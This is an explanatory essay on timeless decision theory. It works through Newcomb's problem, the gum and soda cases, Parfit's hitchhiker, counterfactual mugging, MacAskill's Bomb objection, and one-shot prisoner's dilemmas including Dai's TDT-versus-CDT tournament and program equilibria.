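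Yudkowsky argues that CDT does worse by this standard. Suppose Andy knows that AndySim is a perfect copy, but performs surgery only on his own physical act. He then has to give some probability to a world in which AndySim takes one box and he takes both, although the two run the same computation. Andy can tell before he starts deliberating that this won't happen. Yudkowsky describes such worlds as visibly inconsistent. In one of his examples, the base rate for a full box is 63%. A CDT agent that relied on this figure would expect $630,000 from one box and $631,000 from both, so it would take both. But an agent that takes both boxes can receive more than $1,000 only if the copy has failed to match its choice.

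A defender of CDT can use this comparison against TDT. Machines malfunction and hands slip, so it is *logically* possible for Andy's hand to take both boxes after his computation has returned "one box". The CDT agent imagines something it is sure won't happen, as people do whenever they think about what might have been, whereas the TDT agent imagines that a false mathematical statement is true. Yudkowsky's distinction is about what the agent can know, and he is right that Andy can rule out the mismatched world at the start. It is less clear whether counterfactuals should be judged by what the agent can know.

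Yudkowsky's justification that the agent doesn't know which world is impossible also fits some agents better than others. Someone who has thought about Newcomb's problem for years may already know that they will take one box. They still have to evaluate taking both boxes, even though they know that this is impossible or nearly so, and the justification doesn't apply to them. The procedure still works, because surgery overwrites the output node whatever probabilities the agent had assigned to its values.

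In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under a mathematically false supposition. They acknowledge this as the main open question for functional decision theory (FDT). For TDT, the objection applies fully to deciding which nodes should have arrows from the output node and what their probability tables should contain. Once someone has supplied a complete graph, the objection no longer applies, because the tables contain every number that step 3 requires.

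### A Predictor that only sometimes runs the computation

Few predictors could run a perfect copy of anyone. Yudkowsky's paper allows for less reliable ones by adding a "gating variable", a node that determines whether the Predictor runs a computation linked to Andy's. With probability *g* it does, and its forecast matches Andy's output. Otherwise, the Predictor fills the opaque box with probability *b*, regardless of what Andy's computation returns.

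The gate isn't downstream of the output node, so Andy uses the same *g* for both outputs, and likewise the same *b*. If he sets the output to "one box", the opaque box is full whenever the Predictor runs the linked computation, and is full with probability *b* the rest of the time:

EU(one box) = $1,000,000 × (g + (1 − g) × b)

If he sets it to "both boxes", the opaque box can be full only when the Predictor doesn't run the linked computation, and he gets the extra $1,000 in any case:

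EU(both boxes) = $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − g) × b

The terms with *b* are identical, so they disappear when he subtracts the second line from the first:

EU(one box) − EU(both boxes) = g × $1,000,000 − $1,000

One-boxing is therefore better when *g* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means whenever *g* is above 0.001. A chance of one in a thousand that the Predictor is running Andy's computation is just enough to balance the $1,000 in the transparent box. A few values show how this works out:

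| g | b | One box | Both boxes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.5 | $990,000 | $11,000 | one box |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | $815,000 | $316,000 | one box |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | $505,000 | $496,000 | one box |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | $500,500 | $500,500 | equal |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | $900,100 | $900,100 | equal |
| 0 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes |

The last row shows what a CDT agent calculates when it uses a base rate of one half. This agent in effect sets *g* to zero for every Predictor, however good the Predictor's record. A TDT agent agrees with it when *g* really is zero.

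People usually describe the Predictor by its overall accuracy instead of by *g*. If the unlinked predictions are coin flips, so that *b* is 0.5, the Predictor is right every time it runs the linked computation and half of the remaining time:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × 0.5 = (1 + g) / 2

At *g* = 0.001 this comes to 0.5005, so a TDT agent takes one box if the Predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for an EDT agent. A Predictor that is right 99% of the time has a *g* of 0.98, and the first row of the table repeats the $990,000 and $11,000 that EDT gave earlier. The two theories agree because the forecast is connected with Andy's choice only through the output node. Learning the output and setting it by surgery therefore give the same probabilities for the contents of the box.

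The threshold is low only because the prizes are so unequal. For Andy to take only the opaque box, *g* has to exceed the amount in the transparent box divided by the amount that may be in the opaque one. With $600,000 in the transparent box, *g* would have to be above 0.6, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80% if the other predictions are coin flips.

Accuracy is a poor guide to *g* when the unlinked predictions aren't coin flips. Suppose that 90% of people over forty take one box, that 90% of younger people take both, and that the Predictor looks only at people's ages. It will be right 90% of the time. But Andy knows his age and enters it in step 1, which determines the forecast before he considers any output. Setting the output node then makes no difference to the opaque box, so *g* is zero and he should take both boxes. A second Predictor might run Andy's computation 80% of the time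 and toss a coin otherwise. It would also be right 90% of the time, but with this Predictor Andy would expect $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both.

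## What it prescribes to a single agent: chewing gum, the hitchhiker and harder cases

TDT and EDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they differ on other problems. On some of these TDT agrees with CDT, and on others it disagrees with both. Cases are harder when the agent has already seen some of what a predictor did, because the agent must then work out which of its observations to keep and which to recompute.

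### Solomon's problem

People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. The reason is a gene, CGTA, which makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Gum itself protects against abscesses, with or without the gene. Yudkowsky uses this story as his version of Solomon's problem, whose name comes from an example about King Solomon that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. He gives these death rates:

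| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

He also says that 90% of all chewers and 10% of all non-chewers die, which is inconsistent with the table. By the table's figures, at most 89% of chewers would die, even if they all had the gene, and at least 11% of non-chewers would die, even if none of them had it. This inconsistency doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the table.

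For a TDT agent, the gene isn't downstream of the output node, since nothing the agent computes can alter its DNA. An agent that doesn't know whether it has the gene therefore uses the same probability for both outputs. If half the population has the gene, the agent's chances of dying are:

Output "chew": 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Output "don't chew": 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The TDT agent therefore chews gum. It would do so even if the proportion of carriers, *q*, were not one half, because chewing lowers the death rate by 3 + 7*q* percentage points. A CDT agent does the same calculation and also chews.

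An EDT agent needs to know what proportion of chewers and what proportion of non-chewers carry the gene. Suppose these are 90% and 10%, which is consistent with half the population carrying the gene if half the population chews. The death rate is then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% for chewers and 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% for non-chewers. An EDT agent with no other information about its genes therefore gives up gum and loses the protection it provides.

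EDT's defenders can reply, as they do about the grapes, that the agent's craving has already given it evidence that it has the gene. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the "tickle defence". If the craving makes the gene 90% likely, the agent's chance of dying is 80.9% if it chews and 90.2% if it doesn't, so EDT now recommends chewing.

Eells proposed that an agent that can't identify its own motives should treat its tentative decision as evidence, reconsider, and repeat this until the decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that the decision might never stop changing. He also points out that Eells took this extended defence to show that an EDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who wants EDT to recommend both chewing gum and taking one box would have to explain why the defence applies only to the gum.

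TDT has its own version of the tickle defense, because the agent begins by conditioning on the starting state of its computation. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* applies this to a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. An agent that sees it values cigarettes knows it has the gene before it decides whether to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast still depends on the computation's output even after this conditioning, so a TDT agent can both chew gum and take one box.

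Yudkowsky also asks how the correlation between gum and the gene could survive once people had read the research. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would chew, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which non-carriers follow EDT without the tickle defence and avoid gum, while carriers run some other computation, X, and chew. The gene determines which computation a person runs but not what either computation returns. If X returned "don't chew", everyone would abstain. Abstaining would then be no evidence about a person's genes, and more carriers would die. An EDT agent that hopes to look like a non-carrier by abstaining imagines that its own copy of X gives a different answer from all the others.

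Another of his examples, Newcomb's Soda, has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem but the structure of the gum case. A clinical trial gives each subject one of two sodas at random. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who choose each flavour, 90% drank the soda that creates a desire for it. EDT values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it recommends chocolate. The choice of ice cream has no effect on which soda the subject drank, so CDT and TDT value chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000 and recommend vanilla.

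Before drinking the soda, an EDT agent would rather commit to vanilla, because a choice made at that point isn't evidence about the soda. It changes its mind afterwards, although the payoffs don't depend on when it decides. Yudkowsky regards this as a defect in EDT. He put both problems to four friends, and the three who took one box in Newcomb's problem all chose vanilla. He acknowledges the sample is small. The example is also awkward for TDT, which requires that agents can observe what they want, because the subjects in the example can't.

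### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case Yudkowsky adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. Taking the traveller to the city would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol. The driver is entirely selfish, so he will do it only if he expects the traveller to pay him $100 on arrival. He is an excellent judge of character. Nobody can enforce the payment, and the two will never meet again. Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and has now reached the city.

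| | Rescue held fixed (CDT and EDT) | Rescue recomputed (TDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| Keep the money | $1,000,000 | $0 |

A CDT agent would keep the $100 because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent would keep it too, because once it knows that it is in the city, paying is evidence only that it will be $100 poorer. The driver foresees this and leaves both of them in the desert. A TDT agent sets its output to "keep the money" and recomputes the driver's forecast and whether the driver would have rescued it. It concludes that it would have died, so it would pay. The driver foresees this too and gives it a lift.

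This calculation requires the agent to recompute something it has already observed. If the formula's "rest of universe" included the agent's arrival in the city, the agent would keep the money. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* avoids this by applying its rule about recomputing known consequences to the rescue, which follows from the forecast. TDT therefore recommends paying, but only with this rule added to the formula.

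The rule also conflicts with the first step of the procedure, in which the agent enters its memories, now including the rescue, as part of the starting state of its computation. The post gives no rule for a fact that belongs both to the starting state and to the consequences of the output. To reach Yudkowsky's answer, the agent must use the memory only to identify which computation it is running ("what I do on reaching the city"), not as evidence that the rescue would have happened whatever the computation returned. The graph still has no loop, because the computation has the same output whether or not the traveller ever reaches the city to carry it out.

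A TDT agent can pay even if the driver is fallible. Suppose his forecast follows the traveller's output with probability *g*, and otherwise he rescues the traveller regardless. Keeping the money then costs the traveller an expected *g* × $1,000,000 and saves $100, so a TDT agent pays if *g* is above 0.0001. Yudkowsky thinks real people often face problems like this. He imagines the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions, and argues that decision theories should work for people who meet him.

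### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, a reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains all this and asks for the money.

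CDT and EDT agents refuse, because they know the coin landed tails and paying would only cost them $100. The TDT formula gives the same answer. The predictor's forecast is downstream of the output node, but the coin isn't, so the agent has no reason to recompute how it landed. Setting the output to "pay" changes what would have happened on heads, but the agent now gives heads probability zero.

UDT recommends paying, because it judges policies as they looked before the toss:

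| | Value with the coin known to be tails (TDT) | Value before the toss (UDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Yudkowsky's July 2009 list of unsolved problems includes a version of this case. He thought the agent should pay, but admitted he had no general theory that led to this answer.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* calls UDT "even stranger" than TDT. As Yudkowsky understood it, a UDT agent gives each possible universe a weight that it never revises. It counts every instance of its computation that has received the same inputs, even in universes it would ordinarily regard as inconsistent, such as one in which the third decimal digit of π is 3 rather than 1. If the predictor used a digit of π instead of the coin, a UDT agent could therefore still pay after working out the digit and finding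 that it had lost.

The case for refusing is that the coin has already landed, so the agent would give up $100 and never receive the $10,000. The case for paying is that, before the toss, any agent expecting this problem would want to be the kind that pays. That includes a TDT agent, which would therefore want to replace its own algorithm. Yudkowsky calls an algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. He makes this criticism of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and it applies equally to TDT here.

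### Boxes with visible contents

Gibbard and Harper also described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent looks into the opaque box before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000. If they see the million, CDT and EDT agents take the thousand as well. A TDT agent that recomputes the contents of the box leaves the thousand, because it concludes that the box would have been empty if its output had been to take both. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the thousand. Yudkowsky replies that any reflectively consistent theory would recommend leaving it, and that agents who do so become rich.

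The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a much more unpleasant choice of this kind, called Bomb, as an objection to FDT. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast its choice. If she had predicted Left, both boxes would be empty, but a note explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict its behaviour again.

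CDT and EDT agents both pay $100 and live. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes Left, because if its algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would also have returned "Left" and there would be no bomb.

A TDT agent also takes Left if it follows the same rule as in the hitchhiker problem. The forecast, the bomb and the note all depend on its output, so it recomputes them for each choice. Under "Left" the chance of a bomb is one in a trillion trillion, and under "Right" it loses $100, so "Right" is better only if the agent values its life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. An agent would take Right if it saw the bomb and therefore held it fixed, but if it treated the rescue the same way, it would also refuse to pay the driver.

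This assumes that the simulated agent saw the same bomb and the same note. A computation includes its inputs, so if the predictor simulated someone looking at two closed boxes, that simulation was a different computation from the agent's. The agent would then need some further reason to think that the two outputs are linked. Without one, the forecast doesn't depend on its choice, and the agent takes Right. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw.

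The agent may also be unable to settle on either box because of what it learns from the bomb. The bomb can be evidence that the predictor made a mistake, and the agent's output doesn't affect whether she did. An agent that expects to take Left must conclude, on seeing a bomb there, that the predictor has made one of her very rare mistakes. If it holds this mistake fixed, Left is fatal, so it prefers Right. But if it expects to take Right, a correct forecast would have put the bomb there, so it has no reason to suspect a mistake, and Left seems safe again.

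The hitchhiker doesn't have this problem, because a traveller who expects to pay isn't surprised to have been rescued. So an agent that used its observations as evidence in this way could pay the driver without being committed to taking Left in the bomb problem. Pearl's method for working out what would have happened in a particular case begins by using all the evidence like this. Yudkowsky's post contains no such step, and if the agent only recomputes everything downstream, as the post describes, it takes Left.

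MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent to choose the act with the highest utility when it is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome. Taking Left violates this principle, since the agent knows that it will burn. One reply is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of such things. MacAskill answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his objection just as well.

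The main reply is that anyone who puts an ordinary value on their life would, if deciding in advance, choose to be an agent who takes Left even after seeing the bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, about one burns and the rest pay nothing, while every agent who takes Right pays $100. A defender could add that the agent looking at the bomb may itself be the simulation, in which case taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. This works only if the simulated agent has experiences and cares about what happens to the real one.

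MacAskill thinks such comparisons conflate evaluating acts with evaluating agents. It may be good to be disposed to take Left and still a mistake to take it when the bomb is there. The distinction applies to TDT as much as to FDT, because Yudkowsky also defends TDT by comparing how different agents fare.

In discussing Gibbard and Harper, Yudkowsky had already rejected the argument that an act is wrong because it seems absurd. He describes an agent, Abby, whose brain makes her choose alphabetically whenever she has exactly four options. She takes an 8% chance of $100 over a 90% chance of $10,000, and any other choice feels absurd to her. She can correct herself only by looking at what happens to agents who choose differently. The example shows that a feeling of absurdity can be wrong. But choosing differently would improve Abby's prospects at the moment she chooses, whereas an agent facing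 the bomb expects to die if it takes Left.

### Which problems are a fair test

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that TDT does best in every problem, since for any theory someone could contrive a problem in which it does badly. He imagines a superintelligence that reads people's thoughts and kills an agent's daughter unless the agent picks a box purely because its label comes first in the alphabet. Agents that choose by alphabetical order do well here, but nobody would conclude that choosing this way is rational.

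He therefore restricts the comparison to "decision-determined" problems. In these, the rules that fix the agent's payoff may refer to what the agent decides but not to any other property of the agent, such as its algorithm, genes or name. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the Predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version doesn't qualify, because his Predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin. The gum problem doesn't qualify either, since carriers are worse off than non-carriers whatever they choose.

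The standard for this class is an imaginary agent called Gloria, who works out the expected payoff of each decision and makes the one with the highest. By construction, no other agent can do better on average, because each decision has the same expected payoff for every agent and Gloria picks the best. Yudkowsky's substantive claim is that a fully informed TDT agent makes the same decisions as Gloria. CDT agents do so only in "action-determined" problems, where the payoff depends on acts the agent has already performed and not on forecasts of them.

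The definition also requires that the rules refer only to decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose coin lands heads never has to decide whether to pay, so the problem is outside the class and TDT's refusal isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. But a traveller who wouldn't pay never reaches the city, and so never has to decide either. On a strict reading, then, the hitchhiker problem is also outside the class, and so is Bomb if the decision is what to do on seeing the bomb. Yudkowsky agrees that the hitchhiker problem isn't purely decision-determined, but his reason is that some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe that they will pay. Either way, the claim that TDT is the best theory for this class doesn't imply that it succeeds with the hitchhiker.

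Defenders of CDT, including Gibbard and Harper, deny that the class is fair, because they think the Predictor rewards irrationality. In a dialogue from Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), which Yudkowsky quotes, a two-boxer called Rachel admits that she wishes she were the kind of person who takes one box. She means that she would like the options such a person has, but she still thinks anyone should take the extra money. Yudkowsky answers that the Predictor doesn't reward any particular way of thinking, since anyone who takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. He also uses the hitchhiker to argue that such problems arise naturally, because a selfish driver who wants $100 doesn't care whether his passenger is rational.

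Yudkowsky thinks that CDT agents would choose TDT if they could. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow would rewrite itself today to take only one box, because the rewrite will cause the Predictor to fill that box. But *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* acknowledges that a CDT agent that rewrites itself at seven in the morning has a reason to adopt TDT only for predictions that the rewrite can still affect. It would take one box if the Predictor examined it at eight, but both boxes if the Predictor examined it at six.

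## What it prescribes between agents: when to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The Predictor and the driver respond to the agent's decision by a rule that the story supplies. A second agent with goals of its own may have no such rule, because it is trying to work out what the first agent will do while the first does the same to it. The usual test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who can't communicate each choose once between cooperating and defecting. These are the payoffs Wei Dai used in 2009, with the row player's first:

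| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player wants only to maximize its own score. Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent defects. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 5 each they would get if both cooperated.

### Superrationality

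In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a collection of his magazine columns, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players should cooperate. In 1983 he had written to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D, a single move that would count against each of the other nineteen. His payoffs were a little different. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and if only one player defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

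Hofstadter argued that if reasoning settles the question, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Then the only possible outcomes are that everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and everyone does better if all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way, count on the others to do so too, count on the others to count on it, and so on.

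Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who defected, had lost sleep over the problem but kept thinking that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Hofstadter answers that a pupil who corrects her 49 to 39 changes only her opinion of what the other pupils have written, not what they have written. In his view, a player who switches from D to C likewise changes only his opinion of what the others have chosen.

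That explains why the players' choices should match, but not why they should all be C. Hofstadter's players choose C because they would like everyone to have chosen it, but a pupil can't use that kind of reason to decide that an answer is 49. Someone who favours defecting can agree that all good reasoners reach the same answer and still hold that the answer is D.

Yudkowsky claims in the abstract of his 2010 paper that TDT "formalizes" superrationality. None of the paper's section headings mentions the prisoner's dilemma, but the formula is easy to apply. TDT replaces "all rational thinkers" with a node for the output of a computation, which has an arrow to the act of each player who runs that computation. The agent compares the possible outputs by surgery on that node. Someone who favours defecting can still reject this surgery, as a two-boxer does. But TDT covers cases that Hofstadter's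 definition leaves out. His superrational players belong to a group in which everyone is superrational, and as Fourny (2017) notes, he defined the concept for symmetric games. A TDT agent can also calculate what to do when the other player is a stranger, or when it is unsure about the other player.

### Copies, strangers and the 0.2 threshold

A TDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself. It calculates that if it sets its output to "cooperate", both players will cooperate and get 5 each, whereas if it sets its output to "defect", both will defect and get 1 each.

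A TDT agent defects against an unrelated program that always makes the same move, because that move doesn't depend on the agent's output. Defecting gets the agent 1 instead of 0 if the program always defects, and 6 instead of 5 if it always cooperates. TDT gives no extra weight to kindness or cooperation.

In the mixed case, the opponent runs the agent's own computation with probability *p* and otherwise defects:

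EU(cooperate) = p × 5 + (1 − p) × 0 = 5p

EU(defect) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

The agent cooperates when 5*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 0.2. With these payoffs, the threshold is the same if the unrelated opponents cooperate instead of defecting. Cooperating is then worth 5 and defecting is worth *p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 5*p*, and the two are equal when *p* is 0.2. The threshold doesn't change because defecting gains 1 against an unrelated player, whether that player cooperates or defects, and loses 4 against a copy.

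The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Hofstadter's dollar amounts, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 if unrelated players defect, so *p* has to exceed one third. Suppose his six cooperators had all been running the same computation and had known that the other fourteen players would defect. Each would have earned 5 × $3 = $15 if all six cooperated and $19 if all six defected, so TDT would have prescribed defecting. The group would have needed at least eight members for cooperating to earn more, since each of the eight would have earned 7 × $3 = $21.

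The probability *p* depends on the players' beliefs about each other as well as on whether the opponent uses TDT, because those beliefs are inputs to their computations. A TDT agent that mistakes its opponent for a stranger will defect, and another TDT agent that knows about this mistake should defect too. We should therefore expect two TDT agents to cooperate only if each knows that the other runs TDT, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

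It is also unclear what *p* should be for two strangers who can't inspect each other. Dai thought such players' decisions were logically independent, so both should defect. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who concludes that all players in this position will defect has treated their decisions as linked. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the literature on Newcomb's problem had discussed whether to cooperate with similar players who aren't exact copies only informally.

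Hofstadter gives another example in which the link between players matters, devised by his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who don't get nothing. Refraining looks like the obvious choice, but a player who suspects that another might waver begins to waver too, realises that the others are presumably wavering for the same reason, and presses. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and noted that cleverer players would fall into it sooner.

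A TDT agent that is sure the others share its computation can avoid the slide, because the wavering is a step in that computation. If it sets the output to "refrain", everyone refrains except players who press by accident or for some unrelated reason. If each of the other nineteen has an independent chance *q* of pressing anyway, refraining is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*)¹⁹, which is $826 when *q* is 1% and stays above $100 until *q* reaches about 11%.

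Copies running the same computation can act differently if its output is to randomise. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a billion dollars goes to the sender if there is exactly one. If all twenty run one computation, "send" and "don't send" are both worthless outputs, because either everyone sends or no one does. If the output is "roll a twenty-sided die and send on a one", there is a 38% chance that exactly one person sends, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning. A player who doesn't roll a one gains nothing by sending anyway, since every other player who didn't roll a one would do the same. TDT can reach this answer if randomising is one of its available acts.

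### Dai's tournament

On the day *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* appeared, Dai posted a comment with an example in which he said TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins. An organiser has built two AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares how the other does. An entrant designs a third AI, whose source code the organiser shows to the first two. The organiser then picks two of the three at random to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which opponent it faces.

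Suppose the entrant submits a CDT program. Each TDT AI has an equal chance of facing the other TDT AI or the CDT program, which will defect. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 and defecting is worth 1, so both TDT AIs cooperate. The CDT program defects and earns 6. If the entrant submits a TDT program instead, all three AIs cooperate and the entrant's program earns 5.

So the entrant should submit the CDT program, and Dai argued that this holds whether the entrant follows CDT or TDT. He added that a TDT agent that had to play in person would rewrite itself to defect if it could do so before the game. He asked whether this was a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that TDT is reflectively consistent on decision-determined problems, or whether his game was outside that class.

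Yudkowsky replied that, if he wanted to defend the claim, he would say it was outside. The TDT AIs respond to how the submitted program's choice depends on theirs, not directly to the choice itself, and a CDT program's choice doesn't depend on theirs. Two programs that make the same choice can therefore face different payoffs. But he called it an interesting dilemma and admitted that he had already listed this kind of dependence as an open problem.

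He also questioned whether the TDT AIs would cooperate. They might adopt a policy of defecting whenever the entrant submits a CDT program:

| Entrant submits | TDT AIs cooperate regardless | TDT AIs defect if they see a CDT program |
|---|---|---|
| CDT program | 6 | 1 |
| TDT program | 5 | 5 |

An entrant who expects the second policy submits a TDT program. Carrying out the punishment would lower each TDT AI's average payoff from 2.5 to 1, but an AI that reliably punishes never has to do so. Dai agreed that for a TDT entrant the game has at least two equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own), only one of which involves submitting a CDT program, and asked how to choose between them.

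Dai then changed the game to remove the punishment. In one version, the organiser builds the TDT AIs after the entrant has finished and writes the entrant's program into their beliefs as a given. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs could still infer that somebody had submitted the program to exploit them. He compared the program to a piece of cardboard with "D" (for "defect") written on it. TDT agents may keep cooperating if they rarely meet cardboard, and the cardboard then earns more than they do, but nobody would call the cardboard more rational. He was cautious about this argument because a piece of cardboard marked "take only the opaque box" also does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

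The comparison counters the claim that CDT is the wiser theory, but it doesn't show that a TDT agent would be content to remain one. Dai argued that an agent could gain by becoming indistinguishable from a piece of cardboard. Yudkowsky replied that an entrant who predicts how the TDT agents will respond can't also claim to have chosen before they did. He concluded that the real problem was that his theory didn't fully specify logical order, meaning which decision the other players take as given.

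The example also extends to a larger population without an entrant. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population runs TDT, the rest run CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. When *p* is above 0.2, the TDT agents cooperate and earn 5*p* on average in random pairings. The CDT agents defect and earn 6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, which is 1 more. If more successful agents have more descendants, the share of TDT agents falls until it reaches 0.2. Then they start defecting as well, and everyone earns 1. A commenter in the same thread imagined a child born with a mutation for CDT into a world of TDT agents, and asked what would keep such mutants rare.

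Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, returned to the example with one CDT agent and 99 agents running a "logical decision theory", the family that contains TDT's successors. His arguments rely only on the 99 making the same choice, so they also apply to TDT. If every agent plays every other agent once at the payoffs above, the CDT agent earns 99 × 6 = 594 and each of the others earns 98 × 5 = 490.

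He points out that an agent with a slightly different logical decision theory, which didn't see itself as moving in lockstep with the rest, would also earn 594, so CDT as such isn't what wins. He also argues that the contest is unfair, comparing it to a $20 bill lying in the street. If the logical agent's algorithm returns "pick it up", someone has already bombed an orphanage. The CDT agent takes the money and thinks the other agent foolish for leaving it, but the two agents never had the same options. He concedes that, if "fair" means what a CDT agent would mean by it, the bill refutes the general claim that logical theories do well on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT does. He also grants that the tournament seems a fairly natural situation. Dai still included the tournament in a later list of open problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, and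 asked what it implies.

### Strategies that depend on strategies

Yudkowsky had already described the underlying difficulty a month before Dai's example, in his July 2009 list of problems he couldn't solve. He wrote that his theory worked only where another agent's decision was a function of one argument, the TDT agent's own choice. The description of Newcomb's problem specifies this function, and between copies it follows from symmetry, because the other player does whatever the TDT agent does.

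But a TDT agent shouldn't cooperate merely because it expects the other player to. Against someone who cooperates regardless, it does better by defecting. It should cooperate only with a player whose cooperation depends on its own, and an equally careful opponent will apply the same test to it. Each player's choice then depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, which leads to an infinite regress. Yudkowsky knew how to resolve this regress only for symmetrical players. In other cases TDT gives no answer. If each player's output depended on the other's, TDT's causal graph would contain a loop, which isn't allowed.

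Later work has made progress on this by letting the players read each other's programs. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces the idea back to 1984. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 5 each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1.

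This program is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, it will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment in the code. Running the opponent's program to see what it does seems more flexible, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns a default act to any program that never halts. If that act is to defect, the two simulators would get 1 each.

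*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids both failures with agents that reason about what they can prove about each other. These agents can cooperate with programs written quite differently from themselves, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. The 2016 paper deals with agents that have limited computing power. So the regress has a solution in the prisoner's dilemma if both players can read each other's code. If Dai's TDT AIs could have read the program of the opponent they had drawn, they could have defected against the CDT program and cooperated with each other.

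This solution isn't the only equilibrium, however. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game remains one if each player submits a program that always performs the same act. Two programs that always defect are therefore also in equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. This work also doesn't favour TDT over CDT, because the people who submit the programs can reason causally throughout. Submitting a suitable program causes the other program to read it and cooperate.

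### Who moves first

Game theorists normally solve a game with successive moves by working backwards from the last move. Dai conceded that this fails for TDT agents, because a player can predict a move and respond to it before it happens. The players would need a logical order instead of one based on time.

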